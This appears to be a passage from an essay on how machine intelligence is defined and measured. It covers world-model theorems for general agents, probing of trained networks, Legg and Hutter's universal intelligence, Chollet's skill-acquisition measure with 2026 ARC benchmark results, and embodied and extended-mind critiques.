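The number δ is the failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.5 must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

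Suppose a robot stands in a hall with a stiff door. Each push has a 35% chance of getting it through the door, and it can always come back. The robot also has a red button and a blue button. A questioner who doesn't know the 35% figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press red and then get through the door at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or it can press blue and then get through more than *k* times in 20 pushes.

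The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. The questioner repeats the question for every *k* from 0 to 20 and records only which button the robot presses.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* (red) | Chance of more than *k* (blue) | Best robot presses | Robot with δ = 0.5 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Blue | Blue |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Blue | Either |
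| 7 | 60% | 40% | Red | Either |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Red | Red |

The best robot switches from blue to red when *k* reaches 7. The questioner divides 7 by 20 and gets 0.35, without seeing the robot push the door. A robot with a δ of 0.5 might first press red at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.30 and 0.40. The questioner can recover all the environment's probabilities by asking similar questions about every state, action and outcome.

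Richens and colleagues prove that for a probability *p* and *N* attempts, the estimate is never wrong by more than

**√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )**

For the robot with a δ of 0.5, this guarantees an error of at most 0.15. If the questioner asks about 2,000 pushes instead of 20, the limit falls to 0.015. With 2,000 pushes, even a robot that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within about 0.11. An agent that can achieve very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

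The theorem doesn't require the robot to know about very rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the best robot would press red even when *k* was 0, so the questioner would estimate the probability as zero. A robot that also believed the probability was zero would perform just as well.

### Agents that need less knowledge, or more

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. If the robot has to be in the next room after one action, it needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not whether their chances are 35% and 20% or 90% and 89%. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing the policy of an agent that is perfect at such immediate goals doesn't narrow down the individual probabilities. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then perfect, whatever the effects are, so the effects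 can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, one that includes what causes what. Suppose the pressure in a boiler and the reading on its gauge always change together. While they do, an agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can plan for any goal involving them. But if the gauge jams, the agent has to know that the pressure moves the gauge, and not the reverse.

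*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that chooses its button by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, yet we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof suggested.

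Surprisingly, the theorem holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in. This is because an agent can achieve these goals by wandering at random for as long as it takes, and only needs to know at the start which result is more likely. Cifuentes notes that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best agent needs to know nothing about the world. This exception matters for Υ because Legg and Hutter's agents earn rewards that they can observe. An agent could get the highest possible reward in an environment without knowing the parts of it that never affect what it sees or receives.

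A more serious difficulty is that real agents may never satisfy the regret bound. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then unless it is perfect, it will break any regret bound on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at one step, and has to repeat that step 1,000 times, does only about 0.004% as well as possible overall.

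Lu and colleagues therefore ask which parts of the world an agent knows. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what happens when it logs in, yet be completely wrong about pages it never uses. They prove that good performance on goals that depend on a particular transition guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what the agent knows but can't use the agent to discover facts about the world. The patchy model they describe seems more realistic than a complete one.

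These theorems do not apply directly to Υ. They concern an agent given a goal in one environment, whereas Υ adds up reward over many environments that the agent must learn about as it goes. Υ also gives each complex environment a tiny weight, so an agent could fail completely in one and still score highly. A high Υ therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate model of a world as complicated as ours. The theorems do make it much more plausible that agents with broad and far-sighted abilities have models, as Legg and Hutter would expect.

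### What it means to contain a model

A look-up table can satisfy the regret bound too. Suppose a programmer gives the robot a list of 21 answers, with blue for every *k* up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The questioner would again get 0.35. The list only matches numbers to colours, but by the theorem's standard it contains a world model of the door.

So the theorem shows that a good enough look-up table must contain the same information as a model, not that such a table is impossible. This undermines the idea that Block's kind of machine succeeds without any knowledge of the world, but it doesn't make the machine seem more intelligent. The list also isn't a world model in the earlier sense, because the robot can't use it to predict anything, and it is the questioner who works out the prediction.

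Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Evidence that an agent uses its model has to come from elsewhere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned a maze and could then take shortcuts they had never walked. The natural explanation is that the rats had a map in their heads, because they had no chance to memorise the new route.

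They also write that a capable agent "must have learned" its model, but their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in that model. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent got the policy, which a programmer could have written or natural selection could have produced.

Their experiment has the same limitation. It used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent had seen a record of 500 to 10,000 random steps. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy any useful regret bound, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities fairly well. For agents with the longest records, the average error fell from 0.066 using goals of depth 10 to 0.031 using goals of depth 600. For agents with the shortest records, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they knew little about their environment.

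However, Richens and colleagues had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment confirms that their method can recover a model from an agent's choices when some of the theorem's assumptions fail, but it doesn't show that agents built without a model develop one.

### What researchers have found in trained networks

Neural networks are a better test, because their designers usually don't put a world model into them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers disagree about whether language models have one. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that systems that generate text piece by piece lack world models in principle.

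The best-known evidence for an internal model comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on simulated games, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. They then trained a small second network, a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained network's activity.

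They also changed the network's internal activity to represent a different position, and its predictions changed to match. This is evidence that the network used the information it contained. But Richens and colleagues point out that such probes find the current state of the board, not a prediction of how each move will change it. And because researchers train the probe on the correct answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in both.

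Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it learned to predict planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using a small amount of data, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found did not resemble this law, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

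An earlier experiment by Vafa and other colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), used taxi routes in New York. The network's directions were nearly always valid, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. A driver with a proper map would have gone another way. The network had apparently learned enough to complete ordinary routes, but not to cope with the changed conditions that Richens and Everitt's theorem covers.

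These results don't contradict the theorems. Researchers trained all these networks to predict the next item in a sequence, and an agent that looks only one step ahead needs no model. Such a network may still develop one, as the Othello network did, or it may learn narrower rules that work on the data it has seen. High scores on the training task don't show which it has learned.

The results also depend on what "world model" means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers that use the term differently may not be comparable. The orbit network has a kind of model, since it predicts where planets will go, but it lacks a general law that would help with new questions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose. By that standard, the orbit network's model was good enough for predicting orbits but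 too narrow for calculating forces.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that current AI agents have only fragments of world models, spread across their instructions, the network's learned parameters, stored documents, tools and the program that controls them. These fragments are hard to inspect and update. A policy belongs to the whole system, so testing its behaviour wouldn't show whether the knowledge came from the network or from a tool that someone else built.

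### Whether the source of the model should count

One could answer the original complaint by adding a world model to the definition. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and the ability to learn from experience. They hold that understanding causality requires a world model. Requiring a predictive model adds little for an agent that is good at many long-term goals, because the theorem shows that the agent must already contain the information. Requiring the agent to learn from experience adds more, because a high score doesn't guarantee that it acquired the information by itself.

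Suppose one robot has pushed the stiff door a thousand times before its test begins, while another has never touched a door but has the figure 35% stored in its memory by its manufacturer. If both calculate correctly, they press the same buttons as the robot with the list of 21 answers, and the questioner recovers the same model from all three. Their scores don't depend on where their knowledge came from, as with the player who brings someone else's notes to the coin table. A proof that success requires a model therefore doesn't settle who deserves credit for the model.

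Block gives a reason to think the source matters. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but we stop thinking he is a genius once we know his method, which he found in a comic book. Block still thinks a machine's intelligence is its own if its makers give it general methods of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is its own and not its parents'. On this view, the robot that pushed the door deserves credit for finding out how stiff it is, while the robot with the stored figure deserves credit only for what it works out from that figure.

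## Tests of machines and the rival measure of learning efficiency

A manufacturer can store the stiffness of one door in a robot's memory, but not the rules of an environment that nobody has seen. A test in new environments can therefore show what a machine learns for itself. Testers can generate such environments at random, which is also close to what Legg and Hutter's formula requires.

### Estimating Υ with random programs

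No program can compute Υ exactly, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. They generated programs by choosing symbols at random and used each program as an environment. An agent interacted with each environment for a fixed number of cycles, and they averaged its reward over thousands of programs. They didn't need to calculate weights, because each additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, just as it halves the weight in Υ.

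With this method, Legg and Veness also avoid computing an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, because they use only the length of one program that produces it. An earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one program of 15 symbols.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces a random value. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions. Its first output becomes the reward, from −100 to +100, and its second becomes the observation. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because there is no general way to tell a slow program from one that will never stop. They ran each program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

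They compared six agents. One acted at random, and another, Freq, chose the action with the best average reward and ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first, followed by the three Q-learning agents, Freq and the random agent.

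MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex world model took longer to learn. This supports the earlier doubt about Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple agents, which didn't account for slower learning. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score, so the test rewards planning.

Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols on BF's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computing time. But these are small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness expected a language built around lists to favour agents that handle lists well. They describe their result as a single data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first language they tried.

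It is also unclear how relevant random programs are to the real world. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of under five symbols uninteresting and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. They suggest that a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would make the scores more relevant to real life, but it would be much harder to build.

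### People against a simple learning program

In 2011 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a basic Q-learning program the same tests. Each environment had 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the program.

Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. Another possibility is that people are less general than they think, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. Chollet gives some evidence for this. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only the first resembles the navigation that human brains evolved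 to do.

These explanations are compatible. Neither implies that people and Q-learning have the same Υ, since nine states are a tiny sample of all computable environments. But the result shows that a test can fit the general idea of Υ and still fail to distinguish a person from a very simple program.

A third explanation is that the environments gave people no chance to use their social abilities. José Hernández-Orallo, who took part in the comparison, and several colleagues proposed a remedy called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It weights environments by the other evolved agents in them. For example, simple agents might compete and cooperate, and the more successful ones would survive into the next generation. Later environments would contain the survivors, so an agent would have to deal with others that are already good at dealing with each other.

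Using the Darwin-Wallace distribution would change the scores considerably. Υ gives little weight to skill with other agents, because describing them takes long programs. The Darwin-Wallace distribution makes other capable agents a normal part of the environment, so an agent that can't predict or learn from them should do badly. The formula still adds up weighted reward, so the change addresses the complaint about social ability while keeping Legg and Hutter's approach.

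But someone has to choose the starting population and the rules of selection, and these choices affect the scores much as the choice of reference machine does. An agent's score would also depend on the generation it meets, and could fall as its rivals improved. The new weights reward an agent for learning from others, but they don't separate what it worked out itself from what it copied.

### Skill that developers can buy

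Chollet's 2019 paper tries to make that separation. He asks how much a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed, and gives less credit for skill the more it depended on either.

His simplest example is a table of past situations and the right action for each. Given a new situation, the system finds the most similar one in the table and copies the action. If developers can generate unlimited examples of a video game, this system can play it well, but it can handle almost nothing unfamiliar. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had similar weaknesses. It beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

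Chollet therefore wants tests to measure how well a system handles situations that are new to both the system and its developers. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, over a chosen range of tasks. The formula is

**intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ(C) p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]**

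Here θ is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and ω is how much we value reaching that level. C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback the system receives in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that lead to success, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower.

The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by program length, and they all refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system already has before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives in training, on the same scale. GD, or generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing given both the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If the test only repeats the training,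 GD is zero, and so is the score.

Suppose the shortest good program is 100 bits long, and ω and θ are both 1. A quick learner starts with 20 of the bits and gets the other 80 from experience. A slow learner starts with the same 20 but needs 180 bits of experience, because it has to see the same information several times. A third system has 90 of the bits built in.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
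|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Preloaded system | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

All three reach the same level of skill. The preloaded system's P and E add up to the same total as the quick learner's, but it scores badly because a task can't be very new to a system that already has most of the answer. Similarly, the player who arrives at the coin table with another player's notes would get little credit for winning.

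Yudkowsky's measure divides by resources, so an agent can exploit it by stopping early. Fixing the level of skill also avoids this problem, because an agent that stops before it reaches θ gets nothing. Chollet's formula leaves out computing power, time and energy, though he suggests that others could add them.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which gives the wrong answer when −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and gives each new point the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes information that the simplest account of the past leaves out. His example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it fails more often than other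 rules. AIXI wouldn't rely on the shortest rule alone, since it keeps every hypothesis that fits.

Like Υ, the formula cannot be computed exactly. It also credits only the process of learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An old judge who learns slowly but decides hard cases wisely would seem intelligent to most people. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

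### The ARC puzzles

Because nobody can calculate P, Chollet recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes only what developmental psychologists think people know from birth, a theory called Core Knowledge:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
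- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, shapes, and insides and outsides.

The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second grid to match, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. An answer with even one wrong cell fails, but Chollet allowed three attempts.

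Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private, so that developers couldn't build in the answers. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. He acknowledged that he hadn't measured how much generalisation the puzzles required or tested whether scores predicted success at anything else, and that psychologists don't know exactly what people are born with. He thought a better test would let the solver experiment and count how much feedback it needed.

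### Scores and costs in late 2026

In 2019 no machine-learning method made much progress on ARC, and the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for several years. By 2026 the best models had nearly saturated it, according to *PotARCin* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with more complex puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of its private set (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the 2026 contest four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

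ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to the better test that Chollet had described. Its simple games have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by general models on unpublished games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July.

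In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on its harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published these figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the more favourable harness.

Much cheaper systems also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an open-source language model without internet access. In each game, it tests guesses about the rules with a few actions, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles and games, some public and some private, so small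 differences between them mean little.

| Version | System | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Vakde's small network | 44% | 67 cents |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen's contest winner | 91.25% | Offline, within contest limits |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder's system | 87.22% | Four L4 chips for 12 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Frieder's system | 75.56% | One RTX PRO 6000 chip for 9 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
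| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% | $18,817 |

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 to run at medium reasoning effort, where it scored 38.6%, but $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that efficiency can differ more than a thousandfold even among systems of similar accuracy.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects to crediting the model with the higher score. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while OpenAI's also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. This seems to be modest help, since people who play the games also remember what they were just thinking, and it gives the model no information about a game's rules.

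Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. A good part of that method came from people who knew what kind of test the model would face, so by Chollet's principles they deserve some of the credit.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to track the game and plan. This is evidence of an agent building a model and then using it, which the theorems on world models couldn't provide. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the finding vindicating because he had argued for years that AI needs such models. But he adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and that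 success on ARC doesn't prove general intelligence.

### Whether a solved test refutes the definition

A high ARC score doesn't guarantee a high value on Chollet's formula. The number of actions in ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable stand-in for experience, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. But nobody has measured the model's priors. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and a model trained on a vast amount of text surely has more. Its developers can't have stored the answers to unpublished games, but they may have supplied many of the ideas it uses to work them out, and those ideas would lower its value on the formula.

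ARC Prize now plots scores against cost in dollars. Cost is useful to know, but it reflects computing power, which Chollet's formula leaves out, and is a poor measure of a system's prior knowledge.

Small systems come closer to what the formula describes. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle with no other data and solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The best models have nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-1 as a test of skill, but Vakde argues that it is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if language models are set aside.

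These small systems also support the complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A network that solves 44% of the puzzles and can do nothing else is evidence against the test but not against the definition, because the definition averages over a range of tasks. The slow but wise judge is a better counterexample to the definition.

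A test's failure can still count against a definition by making the definition less fruitful. Chollet expected a machine that solved ARC at a human level to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He admitted that this might prove entirely wrong, as Allen Newell's similar hopes for chess had in the 1970s. ARC Prize replies that each version is meant to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, so it has to release a new version when machines close that gap. This is reasonable, but machines nearly closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, and a measure that researchers must keep rebuilding is of limited use for comparing systems over time.

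### Whether one number can rank unlike minds

Υ and Chollet's formula each give an agent a single score. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such score is arbitrary. They share Legg and Hutter's basic idea that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they object to adding the results together. To do that, one would have to list every type of task, decide how much each matters and combine the scores. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible method would give a very different score.

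Chollet concedes part of this, since he says openly that his ω depends on what we value. He thinks a measure must take human tasks as its frame of reference, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people are a strange standard for general intelligence, since they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of π in their heads.

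*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) presents this as a dispute between realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that all systems have to some degree, and pluralists, who think there are many intelligences. The paper classes both Υ and ARC as realist. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has walked, which works in a featureless desert but would work poorly in a forest. Realists say that ants and people solve the same problem in different ways, while pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees it as the same problem. But if every method that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, so does nearly every surviving species, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that calling something intelligent then explains very little.

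A better reply for the realists is that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, from which the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a general factor, *g*. If abilities are strongly correlated, the weights hardly affect the ranking. Someone who scores 90 and 80 on two tests ranks above someone who scores 70 and 60 whatever the weights. But if one person scores 90 and 40 and another 60 and 70, they tie under equal weights, and a small change in the weights can put either one ahead.

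However, this correlation is found in people and may not hold for other minds. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and throw well, so one could calculate a general fitness factor, but a high score wouldn't mean that a person could cope on the surface of Venus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models score above the human average on IQ tests without having all the other abilities such a score would suggest in a person.

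Current AI models already differ in this way. On an overall index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also leads in mathematics, but Fable leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. The overall order therefore depends on how much weight software engineering gets.

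Leike and Hutter showed that, without weights, no agent ranks above another over all computable environments. An agent can still rank above another over a short list of agreed tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on one or more. On a list of only mathematics and software engineering, neither Astra nor Fable would rank above the other.

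## The argument that intelligence depends on body, surroundings and culture

Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky and Chollet all score agents individually. Critics object that much of what an agent achieves comes from its body, its tools and the people around it. Chollet made this objection himself two years before he proposed his own measure. The critics question where to draw the line between the agent and everything else, and what we can infer from the agent's success, but they rarely dispute the mathematics.

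### Robots without a map

In the 1980s a typical mobile robot worked in stages. One program turned camera images into a map, another planned a route on the map, and a third drove the wheels. Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left out the map. He gave his robots several simple control loops that connected sensors to motors and all ran continuously. In one early robot, the lowest loop moved it away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and the highest sent it towards distant places. If someone stepped in front of the robot, the lowest loop steered it clear, whatever the other two were doing.

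Herbert, a later robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. The hand and arm did not send each other messages. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself.

Herbert is good evidence that a machine can do a useful job in a real office without a central model of it. But the job required little foresight. Dodging an obstacle is close to a one-step goal, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs no model for one-step goals.

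Brooks also didn't reject all representation, and Anna Jordanous's historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his complaint that critics read him as advocating "absolutely no representation". He objected to the assumptions that a robot needs an objective model with one entry for each object in the world, and that it can store knowledge without regard to how it acquired that knowledge. Richens and colleagues' theorem about long-term goals doesn't require such a model either, since the information could be spread across many control loops.

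Brooks's work therefore supports the complaint that the definitions don't mention the body and surroundings, both of which clearly helped the robot Herbert. On the inner workings of agents, Brooks is closer to Legg and Hutter than to their critics, because Legg and Hutter don't insist on a central model either.

### Legs that walk by themselves

A body's mechanics can also produce behaviour that one might expect to require a controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes two-legged machines that walk without active control. Once started on a shallow slope, such a machine settles into a steady gait much like a person's. Gravity supplies the energy, and the gait comes from the way the legs swing.

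Passive-dynamic walkers are powered by gravity, so they can't walk on level ground. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, presented three robots that can, using small power sources instead of gravity. They need less control and less energy than other powered robots, and their walking looks more natural.

Two robots might cross a room equally well in different ways. One has stiff legs and a computer that constantly corrects every joint. The other has legs that swing by themselves and a simple controller that gives a push at each step. If we divide success by the amount of computing used, as Yudkowsky's definition suggests, the simple controller looks far more intelligent. But if we attached it to the stiff legs, the robot would probably fall over, so the controller's score includes work done by the legs.

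This mistake is less likely with Υ. If the legs count as part of the environment, we would have to test both controllers on both pairs of legs. But someone has to decide to count the legs this way, just as anyone scoring Stephen Hawking would have to decide how to connect him to the test.

The walkers are little evidence about general intelligence, because legs that suit a gentle slope don't help a machine guess coin flips. A machine that can only walk is as narrow as Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

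### Where the agent ends

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. Turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on the screen.

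Clark and Chalmers also argue that beliefs can lie outside the head. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

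Otto could have two very different values of Υ, depending on whether his notebook counts as part of him. Suppose he is at the coin table and the coins are biased. If the agent is Otto with his notebook, he can record every toss, and his policy could be the same as that of the woman who counts in her head. If the agent is only what lies inside his skin, the notebook belongs to the environment, and few computable environments contain one. In environments without one, he forgets the early tosses and has trouble detecting the bias. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, because the line between agent and environment has to be drawn before the formula can be applied.

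Clark and Chalmers think what matters is whether the information is reliably there when needed. They answer the objection that Otto might lose his notebook by noting that sleep and drink can cut Inga off from her memory too. They grant, though, that the abilities a person can take anywhere are interesting in their own right. They add that human brains may have evolved to rely on outside supports, particularly language, much as a fish swims efficiently by using whirlpools in the water, some of which it makes with its own tail.

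This reply works for Otto, but it doesn't settle how to treat inherited knowledge. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of his mind. He consults it constantly, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically, and consciously accepted each entry in the past. A player who copied another player's coin records into his own book could meet all four conditions without working anything out himself.

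Clark and Chalmers say that cases like Tetris demand a "spread of epistemic credit", which supports the objection that the definitions give a lone agent too much credit. But their theory also offers a reply, because if Otto's notebook is part of him, a score that includes the notebook doesn't give him too much credit.

### Learning a social role

Another person can serve the same purpose as the notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, who had a good memory for them. Bruce Edmonds, whom Legg and Hutter cite as a critic of universal intelligence, thinks that people depend on each other much more deeply than this.

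Edmonds, in *The Constructability of Artificial Intelligence (as defined by the Turing Test)*, treats the Turing test as a test of whether a machine can take on a social role. He thinks it unlikely that engineers could design such a machine entirely in advance, and expects it to need long training among people. A suitable program may exist in the mathematical sense, since people pass the test and human thought may be a kind of computation, but Edmonds argues that this does not mean anyone could construct it according to a plan. He concludes that development matters, including processes with an element of chance, such as evolution.

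In a later chapter, *The social embedding of intelligence* (2008), he adds that a machine would have to be embedded in society to pass the test over any extended period, and that tests of social interaction are a better guide to intelligence. He returns to the subject in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012), claiming in the subtitle that an "out-of-the-box" machine will not pass.

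Language models have since passed a Turing test, in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen that Ma and Narayanan cite. Edmonds was right that nobody would write such a program by hand. But the models learned to converse mainly from a huge amount of human writing, without the long period of learning in society that he expected. His claim about extended periods is harder to judge because the experiment used short conversations.

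If Edmonds is right about which tests matter, Υ barely reflects an important part of intelligence, because it gives very little weight to environments that contain other people. This is an objection to the score itself, whereas the examples of the walking machines and the notebook raise the question of which system should be credited with the score.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's replies

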